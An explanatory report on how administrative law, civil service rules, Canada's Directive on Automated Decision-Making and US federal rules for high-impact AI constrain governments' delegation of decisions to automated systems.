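# Administrative law and civil service rules as brakes on government use of AI

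## How governments delegate decisions to AI and which rules constrain them

Administrative law governs how public bodies make decisions about people, such as who receives a pension, a visa or a fine. Civil service law governs how the officials who make those decisions get their jobs and on what grounds they can lose them. Both developed around human decision-makers. Governments now delegate a growing part of the work to artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the law that limits how they do so is older than the technology.

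Delegation to AI means letting an AI or other automated system make an official decision, or supply output that an official relies on in practice. In the United States, the White House budget office collects a public inventory of the AI systems that agencies use, which gives some idea of the scale. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, about twice as many as the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies marked 445 of them as high-impact, the federal term since April 2025 for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report.

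### One claim, three points of entry

A government agency can use AI at each step of deciding a claim for disability benefit. After the claimant sends in a form and her doctor sends the medical records, agency staff have to put the file in a queue, find the relevant pages, weigh the evidence, and sign a letter approving or denying the claim.

At the sorting stage, software ranks claims, flags suspicious ones or searches the file. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses such software for disability claims. U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs* describes search tools that locate information in veterans' evidence folders and AI that fills in the memos on toxic exposure that some claims need. A VA official told lawmakers that a trained employee decides every claim. The backlog has fallen below 70,000, from an average of 200,000 between 2022 and 2025, and the department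 partly credits the tools. Sorting is often harmless, but if the search tool misses a page, the official may never read it.

A system can also recommend an outcome, which the official then accepts or changes. The Social Security Administration, which runs the main federal disability benefit, plans a mild version in which AI will flag possible problems in adjudicators' written rationales and give them feedback in real time, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*. A stronger version would match the new claim to similar old ones, propose the same result and draft the reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) warns that overworked officials could use such a system to rubber-stamp decisions. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong,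 makes this concern more serious, and researchers have run experiments to measure it in human reviewers.

Finally, the system can decide, with nobody at the agency looking at the file before the letter goes out. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, draw similar distinctions between AI that gives a person one input, AI that sets a default which stands unless a person overrides it, and AI whose decision only a court can review. Defaults are hard to classify because if officials override only one in a thousand, the system is in practice making the decisions, even if it formally only recommends them.

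### Due process and judicial review

Due process requires the state to give a person notice, reasons and a fair chance to respond, before or after it takes something away from them. Lawyers in Canada, Britain and Australia call this procedural fairness. The duty applies when a public body makes an administrative decision, meaning one that affects a person's legal rights, benefits or duties, whether or not a computer was involved. In judicial review, judges examine whether the body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was the best one. A decision made without legal authority (*ultra vires*) is void.

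Notice can prevent harm if it comes before the payments stop, while judicial review mostly comes afterwards. Enforcement of both depends heavily on the affected person, who has to find out that something went wrong and usually needs a lawyer.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set the test for how much process the US Constitution requires, and when. Eldridge began receiving disability benefits in 1968. In March 1972 the state agency monitoring his condition sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that he was no better. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended in May. It gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He disputed one point and replied that the agency already had enough evidence. His benefits ended after July. Eldridge argued that he should have had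 a hearing before they stopped, as the Court had required for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the official action will affect;
- the risk that the existing procedures will take it away wrongly, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the additional safeguards would cost.

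Eldridge lost. Disability benefit, unlike welfare, does not depend on financial need, so the Court thought a wrongful gap in payments was less likely to leave someone destitute. A claimant who won later would also get full back pay. These decisions were usually based on doctors' written reports, so a hearing would do little to improve them. Holding a hearing for everyone who asked would have been a heavy burden relative to the benefit.

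In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a model replaces the agency's assessors, ends benefits for 100,000 people a year and is wrong about 6% of them. Having a trained official read each file first would lower the error rate to 4%, at $50 a file. This would cost $5 million and prevent 2,000 wrongful terminations, or $2,500 for each. That seems a low price for sparing someone several months without income, so the test favours adding the official. But if the official approves nearly everything the model proposes, the same $5 million prevents almost no wrongful terminations, and the test may favour leaving the official out.

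Claimants may struggle to establish an error rate such as the 6%, because often only the agency can measure it. Without that figure, a claimant has to argue about the risk of error without knowing how large it is. In 1976 the Court also relied on the fact that a claimant's representative could see all the evidence and that the agency explained its tentative view. That part of the reasoning is much weaker when a decision depends mainly on an unexplained score.

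American law also has two doctrines that apply to the policy behind a system as well as to individual cases. Notice-and-comment rulemaking requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule binds anyone. Arbitrary-and-capricious review allows a court to set aside agency action that lacks a reasoned explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) describes a case in which a federal appeals court rejected a change to hiring categories because the government had not supported its claim that new examinations would cost too much. Agencies can skip notice and comment without fully realising it, because programmers make policy when they translate rules into code. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) gives the example of Colorado's benefits system, which applied more than 900 rules that had never been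 through the procedure. The system ended Medicaid cover for breast cancer patients based on income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorised. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute behind both doctrines, does not prohibit computational tools. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, predicts that if a court conducting arbitrary-and-capricious review finds a rule well reasoned on its face, it will probably not ask how the agency used AI to produce it.

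### Impact assessments

An impact assessment is a required written evaluation of an AI system's risks and safeguards, which the agency normally completes before using the system. Planning to use the system triggers the requirement, even if nobody has been harmed. Canada has required impact assessments for automated decisions since 2019, with more duties for riskier systems, and US agencies must complete them for high-impact AI.

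Agencies must assess the risks of their AI systems, but this duty is weakly enforced. The agency that wants the system generally writes the assessment, and the overseer is usually a central office with no claimant before it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the risk information that the White House budget office requires. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a study for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, finds that risk assessment handles predictable, countable harms better than unexpected ones, and structural harms better than harms to individuals. Karanicolas thinks much depends on the spirit in which an agency does the assessment.

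### Procurement rules

Procurement rules apply when a public body buys a system or pays someone to build or run it. They bind the agency making the purchase and, through the contract, the private contractor. They can take effect very early, because a contract can secure test results, access to the model and a right to audit before the system is used on any claimant. An agency that forgot to ask for these may find them expensive or impossible to get later.

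The agency, its auditors and losing bidders can enforce procurement rules. People affected by the system's decisions generally cannot, because they are not parties to the contract. They may also be unable to find out much about the system. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, point out that the trade secrets exception in the US Freedom of Information Act covers technical information about the digital tools agencies buy from private vendors.

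### Job protections for career officials

A career official is a civil servant who is hired on merit, keeps the job when governments change and can be dismissed only for stated causes. This protection is meant for the official, but it can also help claimants, because an official who sees an AI system making mistakes can report it or refuse to sign at lower personal risk. The rule does not mention AI. It applies when managers propose to dismiss, demote or suspend an official, and it binds those managers.

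In the United States, as the Congressional Research Service explains, most career staff have a right to notice before the agency removes them and a right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that works much like a court. A separate Office of Special Counsel investigates retaliation against whistleblowers. These rules address harm to the official, partly before it happens and partly after. The system that the official objected to may have been running for a year by the time an appeal succeeds.

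These protections have recently shrunk. On 3 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that removed job security from nearly 8,000 policy-related positions, fewer than the initial estimate of up to 50,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026). These employees cannot appeal a dismissal to the Board, and their own agencies will investigate their whistleblower complaints, according to Global Government Forum's *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*. Protections for individual employees also do not determine how many people an agency employs. The Social Security Administration cut more than 7,100 jobs, over 13% of its workforce, while it expanded automated and AI systems on its public phone lines, Fortune (2026) reported.

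### Does existing law stand in the way?

None of the four kinds of rules bans delegation to AI outright. Coglianese and Lai conclude that concerns about accountability, due process, transparency, privacy and equal protection do not inherently bar it under American law. They compare AI with human officials, who get tired, have biases and disagree with one another. Results in disability claims, for instance, differ markedly from one official to the next. They think a system that made fewer errors and ran more efficiently would pass the *Mathews* test for due process quite easily, and that due process might eventually require governments to use it. They also expect courts to accept a general account of how the algorithm works and what data it uses as an adequate statement of reasons, since judges already defer to agencies on complicated mathematics. These conclusions assume that agencies build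 and run their systems responsibly, and Coglianese and Lai accept that careless agencies may lose in court.

Coglianese and Lai suggest that machine learning could make an agency more accountable, because somebody has to state the system's goal with mathematical precision. This reasoning fits a model that an agency trains to predict one outcome, but it doesn't fit a general-purpose chatbot well when an official asks it for an opinion. Coglianese has since written, also on Notice & Comment, that agencies will not be able to rely on the most common current forms of AI alone.

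Calo and Citron argue that legislatures give agencies power, and courts defer to them, because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to a complicated world. In their view, an agency gives up this justification for its authority when it adopts a system its own staff cannot explain. In their leading example, Arkansas used software that cut disabled people's home care, and officials admitted in federal court that they did not know how it worked. Rather than a ban, Calo and Citron want agencies to choose technology that adds to their expertise.

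The Supreme Court has since removed some of the deference this argument assumes. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it abandoned the doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The argument now matters most for facts and technical judgments.

Coglianese and Lai ask whether a court would strike a system down, while Calo and Citron ask whether an agency that uses it still deserves its powers. These are partly separate questions, so both pairs could be right about the same software. They do disagree about whether the expertise has to be inside the agency. Coglianese and Lai say an agency can get some of it from private contractors, but Calo and Citron see that as a large part of what went wrong.

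### Two rival claims and how to test them

Defenders of the four kinds of rules say the rules preserve meaningful oversight. An agency that must give reasons for its decisions has a motive to choose systems it can explain. The person affected by a decision gets a chance to spot mistakes, and an official with a secure job can report problems.

Critics say that the rules mainly delay adoption, or push decisions towards contractors who are harder to hold to account. Delay leaves people waiting for money while an agency fills in forms. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an American air-quality standard for which changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. Cohen and colleagues favour strong agencies, but they also think that layers of process can keep people from timely help and that accountability centred on the courts no longer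 works. Some scholars go further and argue that procedure itself does harm.

Both claims can be true of one rule, which might catch a bad system in March and hold up a good one in June. The disagreement is about which happens more, and that calls for cases. Five questions make the cases comparable:

1. Did the rule apply to the system?
2. Could anyone stop the system before it did harm?
3. Did the people affected learn of it?
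4. Did the government correct the error for everyone, or only for those who sued?
5. Who answered for it, the agency or a contractor?

According to U.S. Medicine, an old computer fault in the Department of Veterans Affairs' appeals tracking system closed cases by mistake. The veterans were never informed, and some became suspicious only because they heard nothing. Under a proposed class-action settlement, the department will audit 28,558 files without waiting for a request, and nearly 65,000 more people will be able to request a review. Anyone in the larger group who misses the announcement will presumably get nothing, so even a successful class action may leave many errors uncorrected.

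Good evidence that a rule delayed an AI system would include a working system, the date it was ready, and records showing that an assessment, a comment period or a lawsuit held it up. Ideally, it would also include a similar system that was not subject to the rule and started sooner. A long timeline alone is not enough. For the delay to count against the rule, the system must also be better than what it would have replaced; delaying software that wrongly cuts benefits counts in the rule's favour. Brookings found that nearly 60% of federal AI uses with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier. The causes it identifies are a shortage of technical staff, a cautious culture, problems with procurement and funding, and low public trust. Of these, only procurement clearly falls under one of the four kinds of rules.

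If a rule were pushing agencies towards contractors, the contractors' share of the work would rise after the rule took effect, and would rise more among the systems it covers than among the rest. Internal documents in which officials chose a vendor to escape a duty would be stronger evidence. The American figures are not enough to show such an effect. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* reports that agencies built about half of the systems in an earlier federal inventory in-house. Brookings found that contractors were involved in around 63% of the uses in the 2025 inventory for which agencies gave details, and in 72% of those in full deployment. But most 2025 entries give no details about who developed the system, so the apparent move towards contractors is uncertain. Projects still in development split roughly evenly between agencies and contractors. Brookings offers two explanations for the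 gap between these projects and deployed systems, neither of which depends on agencies avoiding a rule. Agencies may be getting better at building their own systems, or they may be unable to scale up what they build.

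## Canada's mandatory impact assessment for automated decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to score the risks of an automated system before they use it on real people, publish the result, and adopt stricter safeguards for higher scores. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and management, issued the directive under the Financial Administration Act. It took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. The latest amendments date from 24 June 2025.

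Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, traces the idea to a white paper that Michael Karlin, a civil servant in the board's Secretariat, published in the summer of 2017. The paper set out seven principles for government use of AI. That October, Karlin was assigned to draft a directive, and did so largely in the open, with experts from several countries and disciplines.

### Which systems it covers

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five conditions, and a system has to meet all of them:

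- a federal department uses it;
- the department built or bought it after 1 April 2020;
- it plays a part in an administrative decision;
- it replaces or assists human judgment;
- it is in production, meaning that it affects real clients.

A pilot counts as production if its output contributes to decisions about even a few people. Laboratory tests and research do not count, because the government did not want to burden researchers.

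The Directive covers any system that gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, so a department cannot avoid the rules by having the officer make the final decision. It also covers software that isn't AI, such as a set of simple rules that staff wrote from experience, if it stands in for somebody's judgment.

The judgment condition excludes many more systems. It excludes software that sorts applications by age or province, though not software that sorts them by complexity using machine-generated criteria. It also excludes chatbots that point the public to government websites, but not those that recommend a course of action to officers. Systems that calculate costs from a published formula or apply a straightforward legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, are excluded too.

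That is sensible for an age check, but programmers can also code conditions that appear in no law, as they did in Colorado's benefits system. A Canadian department with a similar system could believe in good faith that it was only automating legislation, conclude that the Directive did not apply, and skip the assessment that might have exposed the mistake.

About 97 institutions count as departments. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays some benefits, does not have to comply because its statute exempts it. Invest in Canada and the Canadian Armed Forces are also exempt, but the Department of National Defence must comply. National security systems are exempt too, though the government advises departments to follow as many of the requirements as they can without harming security.

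Systems from before April 2020 are exempt from the Directive until a department significantly changes them. Applying an old system to a new group of clients or upgrading its analytical capabilities counts as a significant change. Security patches do not count, and neither does retraining a model if this has no significant effect on how it works. A department could presumably keep a flawed old system unchanged for years without having to assess it.

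### What a department owes its clients

Before the decision, a department must tell clients in plain language, through every channel it uses to serve them, that an automated system will make or assist the decision. Afterwards, it must explain to them how and why it reached the decision and how they can challenge it. Mabkhout finds all these duties in the 2025 text.

The amount of explanation required depends on the system's risk level and the decision's outcome. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft that preceded the 2025 amendments, gives the most detail. For the lowest-risk systems, a general explanation on a website is enough. Above that level, a client who loses a benefit or service, or faces regulatory action, receives an individual explanation. It must cover the principal factors behind the system's output,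 such as the weights in a score, and how officers used that output.

An individual explanation could be valuable to someone the department has turned down, because it gives them something definite to dispute. But the duty to provide one does not seem to apply to someone whose application waits an extra eight months because the software put it in the slow queue, since that person has not been denied.

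Departments must also test the data and the model for bias before launch, check that training data are accurate and up to date, and monitor results for unfairness once the system is running. They must consult their lawyers from the concept stage. A department that uses proprietary software must keep the right to examine and test it, and to let outsiders do so, for purposes such as an audit or a court case.

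All but the lowest-risk systems also need peer review, the only outside check the Directive requires before launch. The department picks one or more qualified experts and publishes either their full review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production. Reviewers can be academics, researchers from non-governmental organisations, experts from other governments or hired vendors. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* adds that they must hold a security clearance or be able to get one.

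### How the assessment produces a score

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment is an online questionnaire that sets a system's risk level. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to mitigate it. A department fills it in at the start of the design phase and again just before the system goes into production, then publishes the second set of results on the government's open data site.

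The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Questions about data contribute up to 55 points, about a third of the total, and questions about the impact on people and the environment up to 52. Questions about the project contribute up to 22, the system up to 17 and the algorithm up to 15. A single question about the type of decision is worth up to 8.

The mitigation answers are worth up to 77 points, 10 for consultation and 67 for measures such as data quality checks, audit trails, privacy protection and a process for challenging decisions. A department that earns at least 80% of these points, which in practice means 62, takes 15% off its raw score, and a department that earns fewer than 62 gets no reduction.

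The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. The duties in the table come from the 2024 draft, so the adopted wording may differ in places.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Explanation | General, on a website | Also individual, after a refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
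| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Human makes the final decision | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | Basic | Basic | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Who approves use | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is the senior official in charge of a programme, and the deputy head is the top official in the department. At Level II and above, departments must also complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the Canadian government's standard study of how a project affects different groups of people.

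Under the tool's instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But it is an odd rule for risk questions, where a department that has not found out how its system affects some group gets a lower risk score than one that looked and found a problem.

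### How a system can lose its human decision-maker

Suppose a department builds a system to decide applications for an emergency housing grant. The system scores 88 out of 169 points (52%) on its first assessment, which puts it at Level III. The team has not finished its safeguards and scores only 50 on mitigation, which is too low for a deduction. For now, a person must make the final decision on each application.

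A year later the team repeats the assessment before launch. The risks are the same, but the team has now documented its data checks, consulted interested groups and set up an audit trail, raising its mitigation score to 65. That score reduces the 88 points by 15% to 74.8, or about 44% of the maximum, so the system is now at Level II.

Several duties no longer apply. The largest is the requirement that a person make the final decision. The system can refuse a grant by itself, as long as staff carry out quality checks and can override it. The official who runs the programme can approve the launch without the deputy head's approval. Staff training no longer has to be technical or recurring, and the notice to applicants no longer has to direct them to the published explanation of how the system works. Applicants keep their right to notice and to individual reasons for a refusal, and one expert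 still has to review the system.

The deduction can reasonably be defended, because a system with clean data and a working appeal route is safer than one without, and departments have more reason to invest in safeguards if they get something in return. But the deduction can reduce the human involvement required in a decision. Consultation and an audit trail are useful, but they don't replace an official who reads an application and notices that the system has misunderstood it.

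The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says that only a new assessment can change a project's impact level, and that carrying out the safeguards required at that level does not. But every project has to do a new assessment before launch anyway.

The deduction can have this effect on any system with a raw score between 51% and about 58%. It can also lower a system from Level IV to Level III if the raw score is no more than about 88%. A department with good mitigation answers would therefore have to ask the Treasury Board for approval only if its system scored roughly 150 or more of the 169 risk points. Few systems are likely to score that high. Near a boundary, a handful of unknown answers can also lower a system's level. The housing system would fall just below 50% if it lost four risk points.

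The value of a human decision-maker depends on whether people catch a machine's errors. Researchers have tested whether they do, and British law tries to address the problem. Mabkhout objects that the Directive contains nothing on reducing automation bias when a system plays an important part in a decision. If Level III officials approve whatever they see, the difference between the two levels is smaller than it looks on paper.

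### Who enforces the Directive

Responsibility rests with the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another senior official whom the deputy head names. The office of Canada's Chief Information Officer, part of the Secretariat, maintains the questionnaire, helps departments fill it in, and oversees compliance.

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allowed the board to respond to non-compliance with any measure available under the Financial Administration Act. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, describes measures that escalate from training and persuasion to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. The board also has strong leverage over departments because they need its approval for their funding. Bitar and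 colleagues, who worked on AI policy at the Secretariat, reported in 2022 that it had not disciplined anyone under the Directive. The 2024 draft removed the section on consequences, on the grounds that a broader policy already covered them.

People outside government cannot enforce the directive that requires the assessment. In Canadian law, a directive is an instruction from a superior to subordinates. Mabkhout explains that breaking one can have administrative consequences but gives third parties no rights, and that courts generally refuse to enforce such instructions. A person who never received the required notice can still seek judicial review of the decision, but has to argue that the decision itself was unreasonable or the procedure unfair. A missing assessment may help as evidence, but it does not make the decision void.

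The people who can stop a bad system before it does harm nearly all work inside the government that wants to use it. Deputy heads can refuse to approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board can refuse to approve a Level IV system. At the two lower levels, the official who runs the programme decides.

Departments also handle correction after the event internally. The 2024 draft added a duty for them to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and to act on what they learn. That could fix a fault for future applicants, but the draft does not require a department to reopen earlier decisions once it finds one, so people who did not complain may be left with the wrong result.

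### Thirty-two assessments and 409 systems

Mabkhout counted 32 published assessments on the government's open data site in early 2026. The government's first AI Register, released in November 2025, lists 409 AI systems that 42 federal institutions are developing or using.

The 32 assessments are equal to about 8% of the number of systems in the Register, but this is not a compliance rate, because the Register and the Directive cover different things. The Register includes systems still in development, and a department only has to publish its assessment before production. It includes systems from the Canada Revenue Agency, which the Directive does not bind. It also includes weather models, oil spill detection, legal research services and chatbots that help staff with drafting, and most of these make no decisions about people. Conversely, some of the 32 assessments may concern rule-based systems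 that are not AI and so would not be in the Register.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what the Register contains. It analyses all 409 entries, counting what each reports about users, developers, status and personal information. It also codes the descriptions using a framework that separates the algorithm, the bureaucratic process around it, and the discretion of the people who use it. One author coded the descriptions first, and the other three discussed and revised the coding. They did not calculate how often coders agreed, which is normal for this kind of interpretive work but makes the qualitative findings harder to check.

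They report that 86% of the systems are for internal use. About 44% are in development, and 39%, which would be about 160 systems, are in production. Only 21.4% use personal information, and the data used is unspecified for another 24.4%.

The Directive can still cover systems among the 86%, because a system used only by civil servants can affect the public. The employment department, for example, has a tool that highlights essential details for officers who assess employers' requests to hire foreign workers. The government's list of covered activities includes summarizing client information to help officers decide eligibility. Another of the department's systems looks for employment insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing, and a mistake there could cost a claimant money. The Directive also protects civil servants, for instance when software screens their job applications.

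Personal information is probably a better guide, since most decisions about people need it. The 21.4% amounts to about 88 systems. Some of these are in development, predate the Directive or belong to exempt bodies, while a few entries that do not specify their data may belong in the group. The number of systems that need an assessment today is plausibly a few dozen, the same order of magnitude as 32, but it could be twice that. The data fields that Das and colleagues list do not include whether the Directive applies to a system or whether the system has an assessment. Adding those two fields would settle much of the question.

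Mabkhout accepts that many registered systems are outside the Directive but still thinks the gap shows that its effects have been fairly limited, and attributes the slow progress partly to its status as soft law. This seems right about the early years but is harder to judge now. Departments had published five assessments when Bitar and colleagues wrote in 2022. The researchers blamed the exemption for older systems, the pandemic, which had drawn staff away, and, a little alarmingly, the possibility that many institutions did not know about the Directive, even though it was mandatory and three years old.

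Das and colleagues also criticize the content of the register's entries, which would be a problem even if the register were complete. The entries describe technical capabilities and efficiency gains at length, but they rarely cover how the department trains its staff, what officials do when they disagree with the system, or how often it is wrong. An entry on software that checks identity documents, for example, states that it works when certain criteria are met but doesn't discuss poor image quality or new kinds of fraud. The entries therefore give readers little help in disputing what a system does.

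They acknowledge that their study is limited to what departments wrote and did not examine what the systems do. A department that says nothing about training may train its staff very well, but the omission still matters for public accountability because people outside the department cannot tell whether it does.

### Chinook and the Federal Court

The immigration department's Chinook tool shows that these rules may matter little in court. The department has used this spreadsheet-based program since 2018 to display information from many temporary visa applications together, so officers can work through them faster. Chinook also helps officers write their notes. The department says it contains no AI and makes no decisions.

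Neither point would exempt a new tool of this kind from the Directive, which is not limited to AI and covers software that presents information from multiple sources to an officer. But Chinook is older than April 2020, so it needs an assessment only if the department has significantly changed it since then. A visa applicant is badly placed to know how the software has changed between versions.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant refused a work permit argued in the Federal Court that the Chinook software had made the decision. Justice Henry Brown found on the evidence that a visa officer had made it. He accepted that software had assembled some of the input, but held that the court still had to decide whether the refusal was reasonable in light of the record, whether or not AI was involved.

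This approach saves the court from studying the software, and an applicant with a good case wins without proving anything about it. However, it works only for errors that show in the reasons or the record. If the tool leaves out a bank statement and the officer writes that the applicant has not proved sufficient funds, a lawyer can point to the bank statement in the file. But if the tool's layout leads officers to spend two minutes on each application and refuse more of them, each refusal may still look reasonable.

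An argument based on discretion may have more promise. Public officials must use their own judgment and may not let a fixed rule decide for them. Mabkhout cites scholars who think a system that steers officials towards certain results could unlawfully restrict that discretion. Anyone making this argument would need evidence of how officers behave across many cases. The Directive makes departments collect this sort of information, but individual applicants rarely have it.

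### What the reviews changed

The Secretariat has to review the Directive every two years. The interval was originally six months, which proved too short because staff were reviewing the Directive almost constantly and had little time to consult anyone properly.

Bitar and colleagues found several faults in the version then in force. It covered only services to people outside government, although journalists and others had revealed that departments were using AI in hiring. It required a "meaningful explanation" without defining one. Departments had to commission a peer review but did not have to publish anything about it, and the text did not specify when the review had to take place. The rules on bias covered data but not the model itself. It was also unclear when a department had to publish its assessment, although the assessment was meant to inform people beforehand.

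The 2023 amendments to Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making extended its scope to federal employees, required departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review before launch, listed what an explanation must contain, and added testing of the model. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Chief Information Officer's announcement to departments, presented the changes as strengthening transparency, fairness and protection against harm. The assessment questionnaire has also grown. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation, and the staff who run it call it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

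By the fourth review, compliance with the directive was a bigger problem than its wording. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) listed its first goal as to "increase and verify departmental compliance", which suggests that the Secretariat had until then largely trusted departments to comply without checking. The review proposed that, before a system goes into production, the responsible assistant deputy minister approve its assessment and send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the requirements. The Secretariat would then publish an annual overview.

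Other proposals would have ended the exemption for seven parliamentary watchdogs, among them the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, and added human rights to the testing rules. Officials also suggested a list of unacceptable uses for a separate directive, including emotion recognition and police action based only on a predicted probability of crime. But the draft dropped the duty to release government-owned source code, because that duty applied to no other government software.

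The 2025 text includes several of these proposals. Officials must now approve the assessment as well as complete it, and the duties to test and monitor refer to human rights. Mabkhout objects that the public still has no formal opportunity to comment on a system before a department adopts it, which Americans would have if an agency had to use notice-and-comment rulemaking. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* records a related complaint from respondents about inconsistent consultation.

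The government defends the Directive mostly on the basis of its design. A named official is responsible for each system, the safeguards are proportionate to the risk, and the same rules apply across nearly all departments. Bitar and colleagues add that other governments have used the Directive as a model, and Mabkhout agrees that consistency is valuable. These are real strengths, but they do not show that applicants receive better decisions. The natural place to look for that evidence would be the information that the Directive requires departments to publish on how effective their systems are.

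### Delay and contractors

The Directive could slow a project at several points. The department has to consult lawyers before it builds or buys anything, complete the questionnaire twice, find a reviewer who can get a security clearance, and wait for approval. At Level IV, it needs a decision from a cabinet committee, which presumably takes time.

It is hard to tell from the public figures whether the Directive has delayed useful systems. Das and colleagues found that development and deployment have increased since 2022, when the Directive was already in force. This suggests that it did not halt automation, but many of those systems are outside its scope, and there is no comparison group. Bitar and colleagues did not list abandoned or postponed projects among their reasons for the low number of assessments in 2022. Many departments had barely noticed the rule, so it is unlikely to have delayed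 them much.

Government files may contain better evidence. A department that cannot meet a requirement can apply to the Enterprise Architecture Review Board for an exception, and must explain why it cannot comply. Those applications would show which requirements cause difficulty and for which systems. Researchers could also compare the dates of a system's two assessments with its entry in the Register, and then compare its progress with that of a similar system at the Canada Revenue Agency, which does not have to follow the procedure.

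The Directive handles contractors fairly well, because the same duties apply whether a department builds a system or buys it. Buying may add work, since the department has to negotiate access to the vendor's software. The government also keeps a list of more than 100 approved AI suppliers that it considers capable of meeting the requirements.

According to Das and colleagues, departments developed 43.3% of registered systems themselves, and outside vendors developed 38.1%. Microsoft alone supplied 46 systems, about three in ten of those from vendors. The Register is a single snapshot, so we cannot tell from it whether the vendors' share rose after 2020, or rose faster among systems that need an assessment. The department is still responsible, at least legally, for a system it has bought. A department official signs the assessment, and an applicant who wants reasons for a refusal asks the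 department.

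## The US federal rules for high-impact AI

US federal agencies classify an AI system as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, whereas Canada's government rates automated systems on a 169-point scale. A US agency must test, assess and monitor a high-impact system or stop using it. Almost none of these duties apply to other systems.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set out the test in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo it sent to agency heads on 3 April 2025. The memo, known as M-25-21, replaced M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), which the Biden administration had issued in March 2024.

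The new memo requires agencies to cut bureaucratic bottlenecks and adopt AI faster, whereas the old one put more weight on equity and on risks to the public. Most of the old memo's structure remains. Each agency still needs a Chief AI Officer, who both promotes AI and oversees its risks, and most agencies must still publish a yearly inventory. The new memo merges the old categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one, high-impact AI. A companion memo, M-25-22, covers purchasing.

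Unlike Canada's Directive, the rules cover older systems as well as new ones, including those that contractors run for an agency. But M-25-21 excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not apply to a system like Colorado's benefits system. It also excludes national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from its risk practices. The Pentagon must follow those practices for any high-impact systems that the memo covers, but it does not have to list its individual systems.

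### The "principal basis" test

A decision or action counts only if it has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on something the memo lists. The list includes civil rights and privacy; access to housing, credit, jobs or critical government services; health and safety; and critical infrastructure.

AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot avoid the high-impact category merely by having a person approve each decision. The classification depends on how much the AI's output influences the decision. For example, software that recommends denying a disability claim is probably high-impact if the official deciding the claim usually follows its recommendations.

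Triage tools are harder to classify. The Social Security Administration has a model that picks out claims likely to succeed, so that staff can decide them quickly. Nobody loses a benefit because of it, but a claimant whose file it passes over may wait longer, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the model's score is a principal basis for that wait. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, November 2026) reports that agencies class almost half of their triage tools as high-impact.

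The memo also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include deciding on benefits, detecting benefit fraud, assessing the risk posed by would-be immigrants, identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients, and hiring or dismissing federal staff. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

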